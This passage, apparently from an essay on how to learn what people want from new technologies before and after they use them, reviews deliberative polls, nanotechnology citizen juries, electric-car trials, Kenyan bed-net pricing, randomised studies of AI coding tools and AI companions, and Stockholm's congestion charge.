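| Let parties challenge voters and vote counts (opposed) | 49% | 72% | 59% |
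| Audit a random sample of ballots (in favour) | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| "I have opinions about politics that are worth listening to" (agree) | 65% | 75% | 74% |

Participants kept all of their change of opinion on audits but less than half of it on challenges to voters. Their belief that their own opinions were worth listening to hardly faded. The Lab welcomes this as a sign of more engaged citizens, and it may well be one, but on a subject where people know little, there is also a downside to their staying confident after their opinions have shifted back.

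Other studies also find lasting effects. *Citizen Panels and Opinion Polls* reports that opinions changed in two of five policy areas after a six-day event on energy and climate, and that the changes were still there six months later. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* reports that people in Denmark who had deliberated about joining the euro still knew more about it three months afterwards.

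These participants went home to public debates about elections, energy and the euro that were already under way, so their new opinions met some opposition. But someone who discussed AI glasses for a weekend and hasn't seen a pair since could give the same answer a year later because nothing has happened to change it.

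## Technology assessment before people can use the technology

Most of the deliberative polls on AI dealt with products that companies already sold or were about to sell. Asking people earlier leaves more time to change the technology but gives them even less to base their answers on. Researchers in technology assessment have struggled with this trade-off for decades.

### Collingridge's dilemma

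David Collingridge described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To prevent a technology from doing harm, people must know about the harm while they can still change the technology. Early on, they can change it cheaply but don't know what its effects will be. Once the effects are obvious, changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018).

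*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology becomes harder to control partly because groups with an interest in keeping it form around it. Before launch, a maker of AI glasses can drop automatic recording by changing the design. Five years later, insurers may accept the recordings as evidence and people with failing memories may depend on them.

Preferences raise a similar dilemma. After years of use, people have the experience they lacked at the start, but by then the technology may have changed what they want, and shops may have stopped selling the alternatives.

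The dilemma is worse for some technologies than for others. *Moving engagement "upstream"* (Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon, 2007) lists inflexibility, long lead times and large scale as features that make a technology hard to control. A company can update a shopping agent overnight, so the software has few of these features, but customers' habits and shops' payment systems would take longer to change.

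In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge's own remedies included keeping several technical options open and making errors less damaging. The methods described here are instead meant for learning more at the start.

### Three ways to ask early

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. For a typical study, its staff worked with an advisory panel of outside experts and representatives of affected groups, such as companies and unions. The final report set out policy options and their likely consequences without recommending one. Panel members could explain what mattered to their groups, and elected politicians weighed those interests. This works best when the affected groups are organised enough to send a representative. Before a wearable recording device goes on sale, neither its future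 wearers nor the people they will record have an association to represent them.

The Danish Board of Technology developed the consensus conference in the 1980s to hear directly from ordinary citizens. A panel of around fifteen people spends two weekends learning about a subject and deciding what to ask. The panel then questions experts in public over several days and writes a joint report. The panel can raise concerns that the organisers hadn't thought of, though it is too small to show how common a view is.

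Britain held a consensus conference on plant biotechnology in 1994. *Democratic technologies* (Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday, 2007) reports that the participants worried about who would benefit from genetically modified (GM) crops, who would bear the risks, and whether government and industry could handle unforeseen problems. The same issues were prominent in the public controversy that imports of GM soya set off two years later. The participants had therefore identified much of what would trouble the wider public, but this didn't prevent the conflict.

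When the British government organised a national debate on GM crops in 2003, many people who came to its open events had already made up their minds. This strengthened the case for "upstream" engagement, which means dialogue with affected people early in research and development, before major applications or public controversy. Only the timing defines the approach, so organisers may use juries, workshops or focus groups. Its advocates want people to discuss why a technology is needed, who will own it and who will take responsibility if something goes wrong.

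Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon interviewed 24 stakeholders, including scientists, campaigners and officials, and found that they disagreed about the purpose of asking the public early. Some wanted the public to influence research. Others hoped to correct misconceptions before science fiction shaped people's views, or to win their support. One campaigner complained that scientists expected to carry on as normal once the dialogue was over. These aims conflict when the goal is to learn what people want. If an organiser tries to win participants over and they become more favourable, nobody can tell whether they have worked out their own preference or adopted the organiser's.

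### Nanotechnology as the test case

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre, where they can behave differently from the same substances in bulk. In 2004, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended a public dialogue about it. At the time, governments had not yet made many of the big funding decisions, the more radical effects were hypothetical, and few people had heard of nanotechnology.

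The academies' own inquiry had already produced two different results on public opinion. In a survey, those who could say what nanotechnology was were fairly positive about it. In workshops, people who first learned about it and then discussed it were enthusiastic but also worried about long-term risks and control. The survey's positive answers came from an unusual minority, so they were weak evidence of how everyone else would respond.

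To compare the United States and the United Kingdom, Pidgeon, Harthorn and colleagues (2009), in *Deliberating the risks of nanotechnologies for energy and health applications*, held four concurrent half-day workshops in Santa Barbara and Cardiff on uses of nanotechnology in energy and in health. The researchers expected a larger difference between the countries than they found, because British people had lived through the GM controversy and "mad cow" disease. Participants in both places talked more about benefits than risks. Their views depended much more on the application than on the country, and they were considerably more favorable to energy uses than to health uses and human enhancement.

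Gallessich (2008), in *People in the U.S. and the U.K. Show Strong Similarities*, reports that participants saw no problem with using nanotechnology for energy but thought that using it for health raised moral dilemmas. People in both countries also doubted whether governments, industry and scientists could be fully trusted to control the technology. Barbara Herr Harthorn, who led the research, said that people who saw an urgent need for new energy technologies expected high benefits and low risks, whatever the materials or environmental risks involved. Their answers are therefore good evidence that they wanted new sources of energy, but weak evidence of what they thought about nanotechnology, since they might have been just as pleased with a better battery that didn't use it.

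### When the same information divides people

An experiment published in the same issue of *Nature Nanotechnology* suggested a future with more conflict. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008), an earlier and longer account of the experiment, describes an online survey of 1,862 Americans. About 1,500 read only a brief definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on its possible benefits, such as better medical treatments and cheaper energy, and one on its possible dangers, such as invisible monitoring devices and harm from breathing in particles. Everyone then said whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

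Kahan and colleagues also measured two aspects of people's views on how society should be organised. Individualists want people and markets to be left alone, while communitarians give more weight to collective interests. Hierarchs are more comfortable than egalitarians with differences in rank and authority.

| Worldview | Definition only | Definition, benefits and risks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
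| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

(Average answers on a scale from 1, risks greatly outweigh benefits, to 4, benefits greatly outweigh risks. The two columns of averages come from different people.)

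Information made almost no difference to the overall average because the groups moved in opposite directions. Egalitarian communitarians were 0.08 more favourable than hierarchical individualists among people who had read only the definition, but 0.24 less favourable among those who had read both paragraphs. Even the larger gap is small on a scale that spans three points, and the informed group averaged fewer than 90 people per worldview. Kahan and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find a significant difference in the predicted direction. The experiment is better evidence that people's values influenced how they responded to the information than of how far apart their views would end up.

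The study also shows why it is risky to ask only people who already know about a technology. Among participants who had read only the definition, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. The familiar group was also less worried about private gun ownership, mad cow disease and the internet, which reading about nanotechnology can't explain. Kahan and colleagues conclude that a favourable outlook on technology led people both to learn about nanotechnology and to like it. The gap therefore doesn't show that others would come to favour it as they learned more.

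The two experiments measured different things, although their results appear to conflict. Pidgeon and colleagues compared countries and applications, while Kahan and colleagues compared worldviews within one country. Workshop participants can be optimistic overall even if the views of individualists and communitarians among them are diverging. Four workshops would also probably be too few to detect shifts as small as 0.16.

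The questions also differed. People asked about nanotechnology in general have little to go on except their attitudes to technology and business, while people asked about cheaper solar panels or a medical implant can draw on their experience of energy bills and hospitals. Answers to specific questions may therefore depend less on worldviews. Half a day of discussion may also affect answers differently from ten minutes alone with a questionnaire. Researchers could separate these explanations by measuring everyone's worldview and randomly assigning people to a general or a specific description, with or without discussion. Until someone does, asking about an agent that buys groceries would be safer than asking about "AI agents".

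### The Nanojury and its critics

NanoJury UK was a citizens' jury, a small group that hears witnesses and gives its verdict as recommendations. It met in Halifax, West Yorkshire, in the summer of 2005. Its organisers included Greenpeace and the Cambridge University Nanoscience Centre, which had very different attitudes to new technology. According to Gavelin and colleagues, the sixteen jurors spent eight evenings on a subject they chose themselves (young people, exclusion and crime in their area), then ten evenings on nanotechnology, for which they heard six witnesses chosen by an oversight panel.

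The jurors made twenty recommendations and supported six unanimously. They wanted manufactured nanoparticles to be tested as if they were new substances and labelled in plain English. They also wanted public money to go towards long-term problems such as health and the environment, and the government to be more open about how it spent that money. A committee that included members of the public would decide when further juries should meet. One witness had argued for a moratorium on nanotechnology, but the jurors didn't recommend one. Soft Machines' *Nanojury UK*, a blog post by the physicist Richard Jones, reports that the four jurors who attended the launch were very positive about nanotechnology, provided that its safety could be assured.

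Jasber Singh, the jury's research associate, was more critical. In *The UK Nanojury as 'upstream' public engagement*, he argues that the jurors discussed nanotechnology in isolation from the main concerns of their lives. They had chosen the subject and helped to find witnesses in the first half, but the organisers decided both in the second, which left the jurors in a fairly passive role. Most of the scientists and policymakers listened only to the discussions of nanotechnology, although the jurors knew far more about the problems of local teenagers. Singh would prefer specialists and residents to first discuss what they want to change, and then consider whether a technology could help.

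None of the organisers seems to have answered Singh directly, but Doug Parr of Greenpeace, who initiated the jury, defends its results in *NanoJury UK*. He concedes that the recommendations can look like a mixture of the obvious and the implausible, but argues that they raise basic questions about what technology is for. The jurors wanted the National Health Service to offer new nano-medicines to everyone without discrimination. They also said that nanotechnologies would be good only if they gave people more leisure time, including time with their families. These answers suggest that the jurors did connect the subject to their own lives, even though they hadn't chosen it.

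The jury's evaluators called it a successful first step in *Reflecting upon the UK's Citizens' Jury on Nanotechnologies* (Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon, 2006). They later came closer to Singh's concerns in *Opening up nanotechnology dialogue with the publics* (Pidgeon and Rogers-Hayden, 2007), where they argued that early engagement has to go beyond risks and let people debate their values and visions of the future.

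Parr's reply doesn't fully answer Singh's criticism. A jury that must discuss nanotechnology can rank its possible uses, but can't easily show that its members would rather spend the money on youth workers. Whoever chooses the subject limits which preferences participants can express. The forum on AI glasses had the same limit, since participants were asked how the glasses should record, not whether they would prefer the company to develop something else.

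The jury also had little visible influence. A government representative promised at the launch to report back on its recommendations, but Gavelin and colleagues noted two years later that no response had arrived. A dialogue in 2008 was more closely tied to a decision. Soft Machines' *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology* describes how one of Britain's research councils held pairs of workshops in four cities, with 22 members of the public in each, before choosing which medical uses of nanotechnology to fund. Participants compared six uses under consideration and preferred early diagnosis of disease and better-targeted drugs. The council's expert advisers recommended the same two, but they had also consulted doctors, academics and companies and might have chosen them anyway.

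### Looking back after twenty years

Enough nanotechnology has since reached the market to check some of these early concerns. Later regulation was largely consistent with the demand for testing and labelling. European Union rules have required the word "nano" in the ingredient lists of cosmetics since 2013 and of food since 2014. Since 2020, companies that register chemicals in the EU have also had to provide specific information on nano-sized forms. These rules had many causes, and a bracketed "nano" after a chemical's name falls well short of the plain English the jurors wanted.

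Some of the safety worries also proved relevant. In 2008, researchers found that long carbon nanotubes could harm mice in ways that resembled the effects of asbestos. In 2022, the EU banned the use in food of titanium dioxide, a white colouring that contains some nano-sized particles, because its food safety authority could no longer rule out damage to DNA. British regulators reviewed the evidence and disagreed. Participants in the British projects hadn't predicted either case. But Gavelin and colleagues report that participants were at least as concerned about whether authorities could manage uncertain risks as about the risks themselves, and the dispute over titanium dioxide was about managing an uncertain risk.

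Participants' hopes for medicine were justified too. Two of the main Covid-19 vaccines use tiny particles of fat to carry their active ingredient into cells. The distribution of the vaccines also confirmed a worry raised in several of the British projects, that poorer people and countries would miss out. Britain offered the vaccines free to its residents, much as the jurors had wanted for nano-medicines, but many poor countries waited much longer.

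Other concerns have had less to do with nanotechnology than people expected. Participants in one British project feared that nanotechnology would give governments and companies more control over everyday life. Surveillance did grow, but mainly through phones, cameras and online services rather than nanotechnology. Self-replicating nanomachines, which had alarmed some commentators in the early 2000s, never appeared. The conflict that had worried the government most, a repeat of the one over GM food, didn't happen either. Early dialogue may have helped a little to prevent it, but so few people took part that it can't be the main reason. Nanotechnology mostly reached people as an ingredient in sunscreens, computer chips and medicines, and hardly anyone has had to decide whether they were for or against it as a whole.

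The concerns that lasted were mostly about fairness, testing and responsibility. Although the technology was new, people already knew from food scares and medicines what it was like to depend on a regulator. They had no comparable experience to help them predict which devices would appear.

### What people can tell organisers early

Early participants were good at stating conditions. In one of the British projects, thirteen residents of east London considered using nanoparticles to clean up contaminated land and recommended against it until scientists knew more about the long-term effects. A conditional answer is more useful than a yes or no because researchers learn from it what evidence could change people's minds. It also remains useful when the technology changes, as long as the condition still makes sense.

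People could also say who should decide. In a survey at a Bristol event for students, 52% wanted scientists, the government and the public to decide together how to control nanotechnology research. Another 13% wanted the public to vote on funding, and 13% thought scientists were better equipped to decide. These preferences depend on whom people trust, which they can judge without having used a product.

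How well the answers represent other people's views depends on how organisers recruit participants. Gavelin and colleagues compared projects that recruited people differently. One series of events drew audiences who were already interested in science, some of whom had paid to attend, and these audiences were more supportive of nanotechnology. Two other projects paid people to take part and mostly didn't tell them the subject in advance, and these participants were somewhat more sceptical.

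Early engagement is much weaker at predicting how people will value a feature once they use it. Participants in the 2008 workshops worried that devices which both diagnosed a condition and released the treatment might take control away from patients. In 2024, England's health service began widely rolling out a comparable technology for type 1 diabetes, though it doesn't depend on nanotechnology. A sensor measures the patient's glucose and a pump adjusts much of their insulin automatically. Many users say it frees them from constant decisions about their condition.

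These users aren't the people who attended the workshops, and someone who has managed diabetes for years has more reason to welcome such a device than a healthy person imagining one. But the comparison shows how people can know what they value and still misjudge a product. Overall, participants in the 2008 workshops wanted technologies that would help them take control of their own health. They assumed that an automatic device would reduce that control, and they couldn't test this. A research council that recorded only their unease about the device would have missed the desire for control behind it, which was the part of their answer most likely to stay true.

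## Preferences before and after use

The workshop participants who worried about automatic medical devices had no way to try one. Once a product exists, researchers can lend it to people and ask them the same questions before and after they use it. Transport researchers did this with electric cars around 2010, when hardly anyone had driven one. They relied mostly on surveys of hypothetical choices, so their results depend on how such surveys work.

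### How choices become weights

In a stated-choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between described products, and the descriptions change each time. One question might offer a car with a range of 150 km for €25,000 and another with a range of 250 km for €30,000. The researcher doesn't ask how much range matters, but infers it by assuming that the value of each car is a weighted sum of its attributes:

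V = w₁·price + w₂·range + w₃·charging points + …

The probability of choosing a car then follows the same formula as in the Boltzmann-rational model, with V in place of β·U. A computer searches for the weights that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The attributes have to vary independently for this to work. If every extra 100 km came with an extra €5,000, no one could tell from the choices how much each one mattered.

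Suppose the weights are −0.2 for each €1,000 of price and 0.01 for each kilometre of range. An extra 100 km of range then adds 1 to a car's value, as much as taking €5,000 off the price.

The estimated weights also depend on how consistently people choose. Someone who keeps the same priorities but makes fewer random slips will appear to give every attribute more weight. Researchers who compare two surveys therefore have to assume that at least one weight stayed the same, and measure the others against it.

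| Extra price for 100 km more range | Before use | After use, if only the weight on range doubles | After use, if all weights double |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2,500 | 62% | 82% | 73% |
| €5,000 | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| €10,000 | 27% | 50% | 12% |

(Each figure is the share of people who choose the car with the longer range.)

In the last column, people still think 100 km is worth €5,000 and have only become more consistent. In the middle column, they now think it is worth €10,000.

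People may respond to a number describing an unfamiliar product without knowing what the number means for them. Someone who has never planned a week around charging a car can't easily say whether a range of 150 km is enough. Jensen (2014), in *Assessing the Impact of Direct Experience on Individual Preferences and Attitudes*, recounts that in 1996 the transport researcher Kenneth Kurani and his colleagues doubted that people could have preferences about limited range or home charging before experiencing them.

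The researcher also decides which attributes to include, and may overlook some that only users would think of. All 17 earlier surveys on alternative-fuel cars that Jensen reviewed included the purchase price, but hardly any covered charging options. A Dutch team added the ability to attach a tow hitch only after a pilot study showed that people cared about it. Bühler, Cocron and colleagues (2014), in *Is EV experience related to EV acceptance?*, note that fun and smooth driving came up as advantages only in studies of people who had driven an electric car.

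Predictions based on such surveys have often been too high. Jensen cites American researchers who predicted a 42% market share for electric cars from hypothetical choices alone, but only 18% when they also used data on real purchases. This gap comes partly from inexperience and partly from people choosing more freely when they don't have to pay.

### Really new products

The marketing researcher Steve Hoeffler addressed this problem in *Measuring Preferences for Really New Products* (2003). *Consumers' Response to Really New Products* (Feurer, Hoeffler and colleagues, 2021) defines a really new product as one that transforms or creates a product category and changes how people behave. A refrigerator that cools food with sound waves doesn't qualify, because people would use it like any other refrigerator. A self-driving car does, and so presumably does a shopping agent, since its owner stops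 choosing groceries and starts checking the agent's choices.

Hoeffler suggests that people faced with such a product first ask what it is and then what it would do for them. He added an aid for each question to the standard ways of measuring preferences. An analogy, such as comparing a shopping agent to a human assistant with a company card, helps people understand what the product is. Mental simulation, in which people imagine using the product in their own lives, helps them judge whether it would be useful.

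According to Feurer and colleagues, these aids can resolve part of people's uncertainty about how useful a product would be. This gain is modest, and people can feel more certain and still be wrong. For example, a person who vividly imagines an agent that never buys the wrong thing may become confident about how useful it would be, even though no such product exists.

The aids can also influence the answer. Feurer and colleagues describe research on early digital cameras in which the first plausible category people heard strongly affected what they expected and preferred. People may therefore give different answers about a shopping agent introduced as "an assistant" than about one introduced as "an automatic subscription".

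People's ratings of a product they imagine using also depend on how they are told to imagine it. *Mental Simulation and Product Evaluation* (Zhao, Hoeffler and Zauberman, 2011) compared imagining the process of using a product with imagining its benefits. Imagining the benefits raised ratings more when people were thinking analytically, while imagining the process raised them more when people were relying on their feelings. Both effects reversed for products that people buy mainly for pleasure. A company could therefore choose the instructions that produce the rating it wants, and a higher rating isn't necessarily more accurate.

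Other researchers have tried to improve the survey by teaching people first or by adding data on what they buy. *Consumer evaluations of "really new" services* describes a choice survey that had to teach potential buyers the pros and cons of a traffic information service. Like the briefings for a deliberative poll, this teaching could be slanted. In *Product launches with new attributes*, Ellickson, Lovett and Ranjan linked people's survey choices to long records of their purchases. This made the survey better at predicting what they bought months later, even when a product had attributes nobody had sold before. But the method requires a history of similar purchases, which exists for a new flavour of yogurt but not for a first AI agent.

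### Three months with an electric car

A demonstration project in Denmark lent households an electric car for three months. Jensen, Cherchi and Mabit (2013), in *On the stability of preferences and attitudes*, surveyed 369 volunteers who had a driving licence and a car in the household. Each volunteer chose several times between an electric car and a conventional one, with descriptions based on the kind of car they might buy next. They answered the same survey again after using the electric car.

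After three months, people put about twice as much weight on driving range as before. The weight they put on top speed, running costs, battery life, and charging in city centres and at train stations had also changed substantially. But their environmental concern hadn't changed, and neither had its effect on whether they chose the electric car.

We would expect this if people already knew how much they cared about the environment but had to learn what a limited range was like. The volunteers may also have started out unusually concerned about the environment, which would have left little room for an increase.

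Respondents came to think more highly of how the electric car drove, and this change was larger among women. They also worried less about charging it. However, they became more worried about whether they could still get everywhere they needed to go, and Jensen reports that they chose the electric car only half as often as before. A manufacturer that only asked whether people had enjoyed the drive would have missed the fall in demand.

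Some of the change may have started before anyone drove the car. In a later round of the Danish survey, all applicants answered the first questionnaire, but only some already knew they would get a car. Those who knew gave more weight to range, running costs and the number of battery stations. Perhaps they thought harder about these factors because they would soon depend on them. If so, researchers could improve answers about a shopping agent by telling people they will have to use the settings they choose.

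In an Irish choice experiment, *The impact of learning and short term experience on preferences* (2021), people received information about electric cars and spent a few minutes with one, and were then willing to pay significantly more for extra range. They can't have learned in a few minutes how range would affect them over a year, so the information or the extra attention probably explains much of the increase. Either could also explain part of the Danish result.

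### The Berlin trial

A trial in Berlin seems at first to contradict the Danish one. Starting in 2009, 80 people in two groups of 40 each had a six-month lease on an electric MINI with a range of about 168 km. Franke and Krems (2013), in *What drives range preferences in electric vehicle users?*, asked them what range they would consider "quite short, but just acceptable". Among 39 people who answered before and after three months of use, the average answer fell from 145 km to 124 km.

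Other researchers have described this as a fall from 145 to 136 km. But 136 km is the average for 78 people after use, about half of whom hadn't answered the question beforehand.

Before using the car, the range people wanted had little to do with how far they travelled in a typical week. After three months, people who travelled further asked for more range. This comparison used data from only 35 people, so the size of the change is uncertain. They had already recorded a week of their journeys before giving their first answer, which suggests that having the facts about their travel wasn't enough for their answers to reflect it.

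People whose usual car went further on a full tank tended to ask for more range, even after three months of driving an electric car. Franke and Krems think these drivers used their familiar car as a reference point. The relationship was only moderate, but it suggests that experience with one product can influence how people judge another.

A driver can put more weight on range after the trial and still accept a lower minimum, because the weight is how much each extra kilometre matters and the minimum is the range at which a car becomes acceptable. For example, a driver might value range at 0.01 × (range − 145) before the trial and at 0.02 × (range − 124) afterwards, where zero means just acceptable.

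| Range of the car | Value before use | Value after use |
|---|---|---|
| 80 km | −0.65 | −0.88 |
| 124 km | −0.21 | 0 |
| 145 km | 0 | 0.42 |
| 200 km | 0.55 | 1.52 |

This driver now accepts a car with a shorter range, but cares twice as much about each kilometre above or below the minimum. They may therefore turn down the electric car more often when a longer-range car is available, which would fit the Danish choices. The example shows only that the results are compatible, since the trials involved different drivers, cars and questions.

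The Berlin results on buying are less clear. Franke, Bühler and colleagues (2012), in *Enhancing sustainability of electric vehicles*, report that the share of users who would pay a third more for an electric car than for a comparable conventional one fell from 64% to 51%. Only the first group of 40 users was included, so the fall represents about five people. Their general attitude to electric cars improved over the same period, from 4.62 to 4.91 on a six-point scale. Bühler and colleagues later analysed 79 users from both groups and found no significant change in attitudes or intentions to buy, although users had become more willing to recommend an electric car.

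The timing of the second survey can also matter. Franke, Günther and colleagues found in *Does this range suit me?*, a trial with 72 users, that satisfaction with the car's range dropped at first and then rose with experience. A company that surveyed its customers two weeks after they started using an agent might similarly reach them when they were most disappointed.

### Why early adopters mislead

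More than 1,000 people applied for the Berlin trial, which required users to pay €400 a month and install a charging station at home. The organisers tried to choose a varied group, but 85% of the users were men, compared with 51% of Germans who always had access to a car. Only 10% of the users had a household income below €3,000 a month, compared with 65% of those Germans. Because the trial surveyed the same people twice, it can show how their preferences changed, but not whether people who would never have applied would change in the same way.

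A simple example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that 20% of people adopt a product and gain 6 each, while the other 80% would lose 1 each if they used it. If everyone used it, the average effect would be:

0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4

A survey of users would correctly find a gain of 6, but this is fifteen times the population average. If nonusers would lose 2 each instead of 1, the average would become −0.4 and users would still report 6. Surveying more users wouldn't help, because the missing information is about nonusers.

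Which number matters depends on the decision. If the product is optional, the 80% can avoid it, so a company can sell it to the others without making anyone worse off. The average of 0.4 matters when an employer plans to make everyone use an agent, or when a supermarket plans to replace its website with one. Even then, four people in five would be worse off despite the positive average.

The example also assumes that the product affects only the people who use it, which isn't true of recording glasses.

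### Bed nets at random prices

Researchers can separate the effect of trying a product from the effect of who chooses to try it by randomizing who gets a good opportunity to do so. Dupas (2014), in *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products*, did this in rural Kenya with a new type of antimalarial bed net. It was more comfortable and lasted longer than the nets people knew, but local shops didn't sell it.

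The experiment had two stages:

1. Dupas's team gave 1,120 households a voucher for one net. A random draw set the price, which ranged from nothing to $3.80, or about twice the daily wage for casual farm work.
2. A year later, every household in four of the six areas received a voucher for another net, and this time they all faced the same price of $2.30.

Only 7% of households bought the first net at $3.80, while more than 60% bought it at $0.75 and 98% took it when it was free. The free nets therefore reached people who would never have paid for one, and whom a study of ordinary customers would have missed.

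Households that had been offered a bed net for $0.75 or less were 7.2 percentage points more likely to buy one at $2.30 a year later (roughly 22%, compared with 15%). Most of them still had a working net, so they were paying for an additional one. Because the earlier prices were assigned at random, greater initial interest in bed nets can't explain the difference.

The 7.2 points are an average over all of these households, including some that would have bought the first net even at a high price. Suppose the low price led 50 more households in every 100 to try the net, and affected later purchases only in that way. The extra 7.2 later buyers per 100 households would then be about 14 for every 100 that tried the net because of the low price.

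Dupas attributes the increase to what people learned from using the net. She found no sign that people who got something cheaply would refuse to pay more for it later, which aid workers had feared. In the earlier experiments, an arbitrary first price influenced later ones, but here each voucher also showed the recommended retail price and the size of the discount, so households had little reason to think that the net was worth only what they had paid.

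Learning can also reduce demand. Dupas discusses another programme in Kenya that gave schoolchildren free treatment against intestinal worms. When the organisers introduced a small fee, the share of children treated fell from 75% to 19%. Dupas suggests that families had learned from the free programme that treatment wasn't worth the cost to them, partly because some of the benefit goes to other people, who become less likely to catch worms.

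In the first year, households also bought more bed nets if more of their neighbours had received a large discount, apparently because they heard about the product. In the second year, households with more such neighbours bought fewer nets, probably because the neighbours' nets had reduced the risk of malaria. Someone who saw only the second-year purchases might have concluded that the neighbours had warned these households against the nets.

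A company could run a similar experiment with a shopping agent by offering random groups of people different prices for the first year and the same price for the second. However, people may also pay for the second year because they have lost the habit of shopping. The bed nets were a simpler case because almost everyone wants to avoid malaria and mainly had to learn how well the net worked.

### What lead users are good evidence for

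Early adopters are poor guides to what everyone else wants, but some of them can provide valuable evidence of another kind. In 1986 the innovation researcher Eric von Hippel defined lead users as people who have a need months or years before most of the market does and who would benefit a great deal from a solution. They often build one themselves because no company sells it yet.

Early adopters and lead users overlap, but an early adopter may simply enjoy new gadgets. The OpenClaw user who set up an alert for when the agent consumed too much text looks more like a lead user. That person had found a problem that many later customers of AI agents could have and already tried to fix it.

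In 1988 von Hippel and Glen Urban tested the idea with software for designing circuit boards. They identified lead users in a survey, invited some of them to help design a new system, and showed the design to the wider group of users. Almost four-fifths of that group preferred it to the alternatives, including the best system on the market.

Lead users can therefore help a company discover which problems will arise and what might solve them. They are not good evidence of how many people will have the problem or what they would pay to solve it, because von Hippel's definition selects people with unusually strong needs. For this reason, the final step of his method is to check the lead users' ideas with ordinary customers. This check has limits when the product is really new, since ordinary customers may not recognise the problem until they have it, whereas circuit board designers already knew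 what they were missing.

### Randomised studies of AI use

Even people who have used AI may misjudge what it did for them. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 experienced programmers as they completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%, but they had taken 19% longer when they could use it.

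Programmers now have far better tools, so the 19% figure doesn't describe current AI. But the gap between experience and belief is still relevant. Nobody did the same task twice, so the programmers couldn't directly observe how long it would have taken without AI. The owner of a shopping agent has the same difficulty judging whether it saves money, because they never see the bill for the groceries they would have chosen themselves.

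METR's follow-up with newer tools had a different problem. In February 2026, METR reported that many programmers were withholding tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI would probably have helped most with those tasks, so the experiment likely underestimated its benefits. Random assignment removes the influence of people's choices only if they accept the assignment, which becomes harder once they rely on a technology.

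### AI companions and loneliness

For AI companions, it is especially important to distinguish the technology's effects from differences in who chooses to use it. 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

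AI friends may have made them lonelier, for example by taking up time they would have spent with other people. Or lonely people may have been more likely to look for an AI friend. Something else, such as moving to a new city, could also have led to both.

The second explanation could produce a large gap on its own. Suppose that 30% of young people are lonely, and that half of the lonely and a quarter of the rest use an AI companion. Then 46% of users would be lonely, compared with 22% of non-users, even if the companion had no effect. If it ended the loneliness of one in five lonely users, 37% of users would be lonely, and companions would still look harmful in the survey.

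The survey makes it less likely that most people who use AI companions do so because they lack close friends in person. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without one used an AI companion, they would make up only about a fifth of companion users.

Experiments have given mixed results. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), found that a short conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. This suggests that people can get comfort from an AI companion, but the effect of a short conversation may not carry over to a much longer friendship.

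Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier and spent less time socialising. But participants chose how much to use it, so this comparison has the same weakness as the Gallup survey, even though the experiment was randomised.

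A better test would pay a random half of existing AI companion users to stop for a month. Economists did this with Facebook users before the 2018 US elections. People who stayed off the site became slightly happier, and they used it less even after the payments ended. A similar study of AI companions could show whether regular users become less lonely without them, and how many want to go back. It would provide little evidence about young people who have never had an AI friend. Some isolated users might also find a month without one very hard, so the researchers would need to offer them support.

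## Telling learning apart from getting used to something

Taking AI companions away for a month could show whether regular users miss them, but not why. People who come to approve of a product after living with it may have learned what it does, or they may have adapted to it, meaning that their attitude changed because they got used to it, without learning any facts about it.

Suppose a customer opposed using a shopping agent because they expected it to get orders wrong constantly, then found that it rarely did. They have corrected a mistake, so a company has good reason to go by their new view. Another customer disliked the idea of a program choosing their food, and after six months no longer minds. Nothing has shown that their earlier view was wrong, and they might have been just as content if they had kept choosing for themselves.

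| | If people learned | If people adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the effects | Change, and approval changes with them | Can stay the same while approval rises |
| Different groups | Those who gain become more favourable, those who lose become less so | Groups become more favourable whether they gain or lose |
| If someone takes it away | Approval lasts, because people remember what it did | People object at first, then get used to being without it |

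People can learn about a technology and get used to it at the same time, and researchers rarely get to take it away again. The best evidence comes from congestion charges, which are tolls for driving in a crowded part of a city. Pollsters asked Stockholm residents about their city's charge for seven years.

### Stockholm's change of heart

In 2002 Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor promised not to introduce road tolls. After the election, the Social Democrats needed the Greens to form a national government, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial. The trial began in January 2006. Traffic into and out of the inner city fell by about a fifth, and congestion by 30–50%. In a referendum that September, 53% voted to keep the tolls.

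*The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compares six surveys that asked residents how they would vote on the charges and whether the charges would reduce, or had reduced, congestion.

| Survey | Support, among those with an opinion | Large benefits for congestion | Some benefits | No benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 43% | 25% | 56% | 19% |
| 2005 | 34% | 19% | 59% | 22% |
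| 2006 | 53% | 31% | 53% | 17% |
| 2007 | 65% | 31% | 55% | 14% |
| 2010 | 67% | 15% | 62% | 24% |
| 2011 | 68% | 22% | 53% | 24% |

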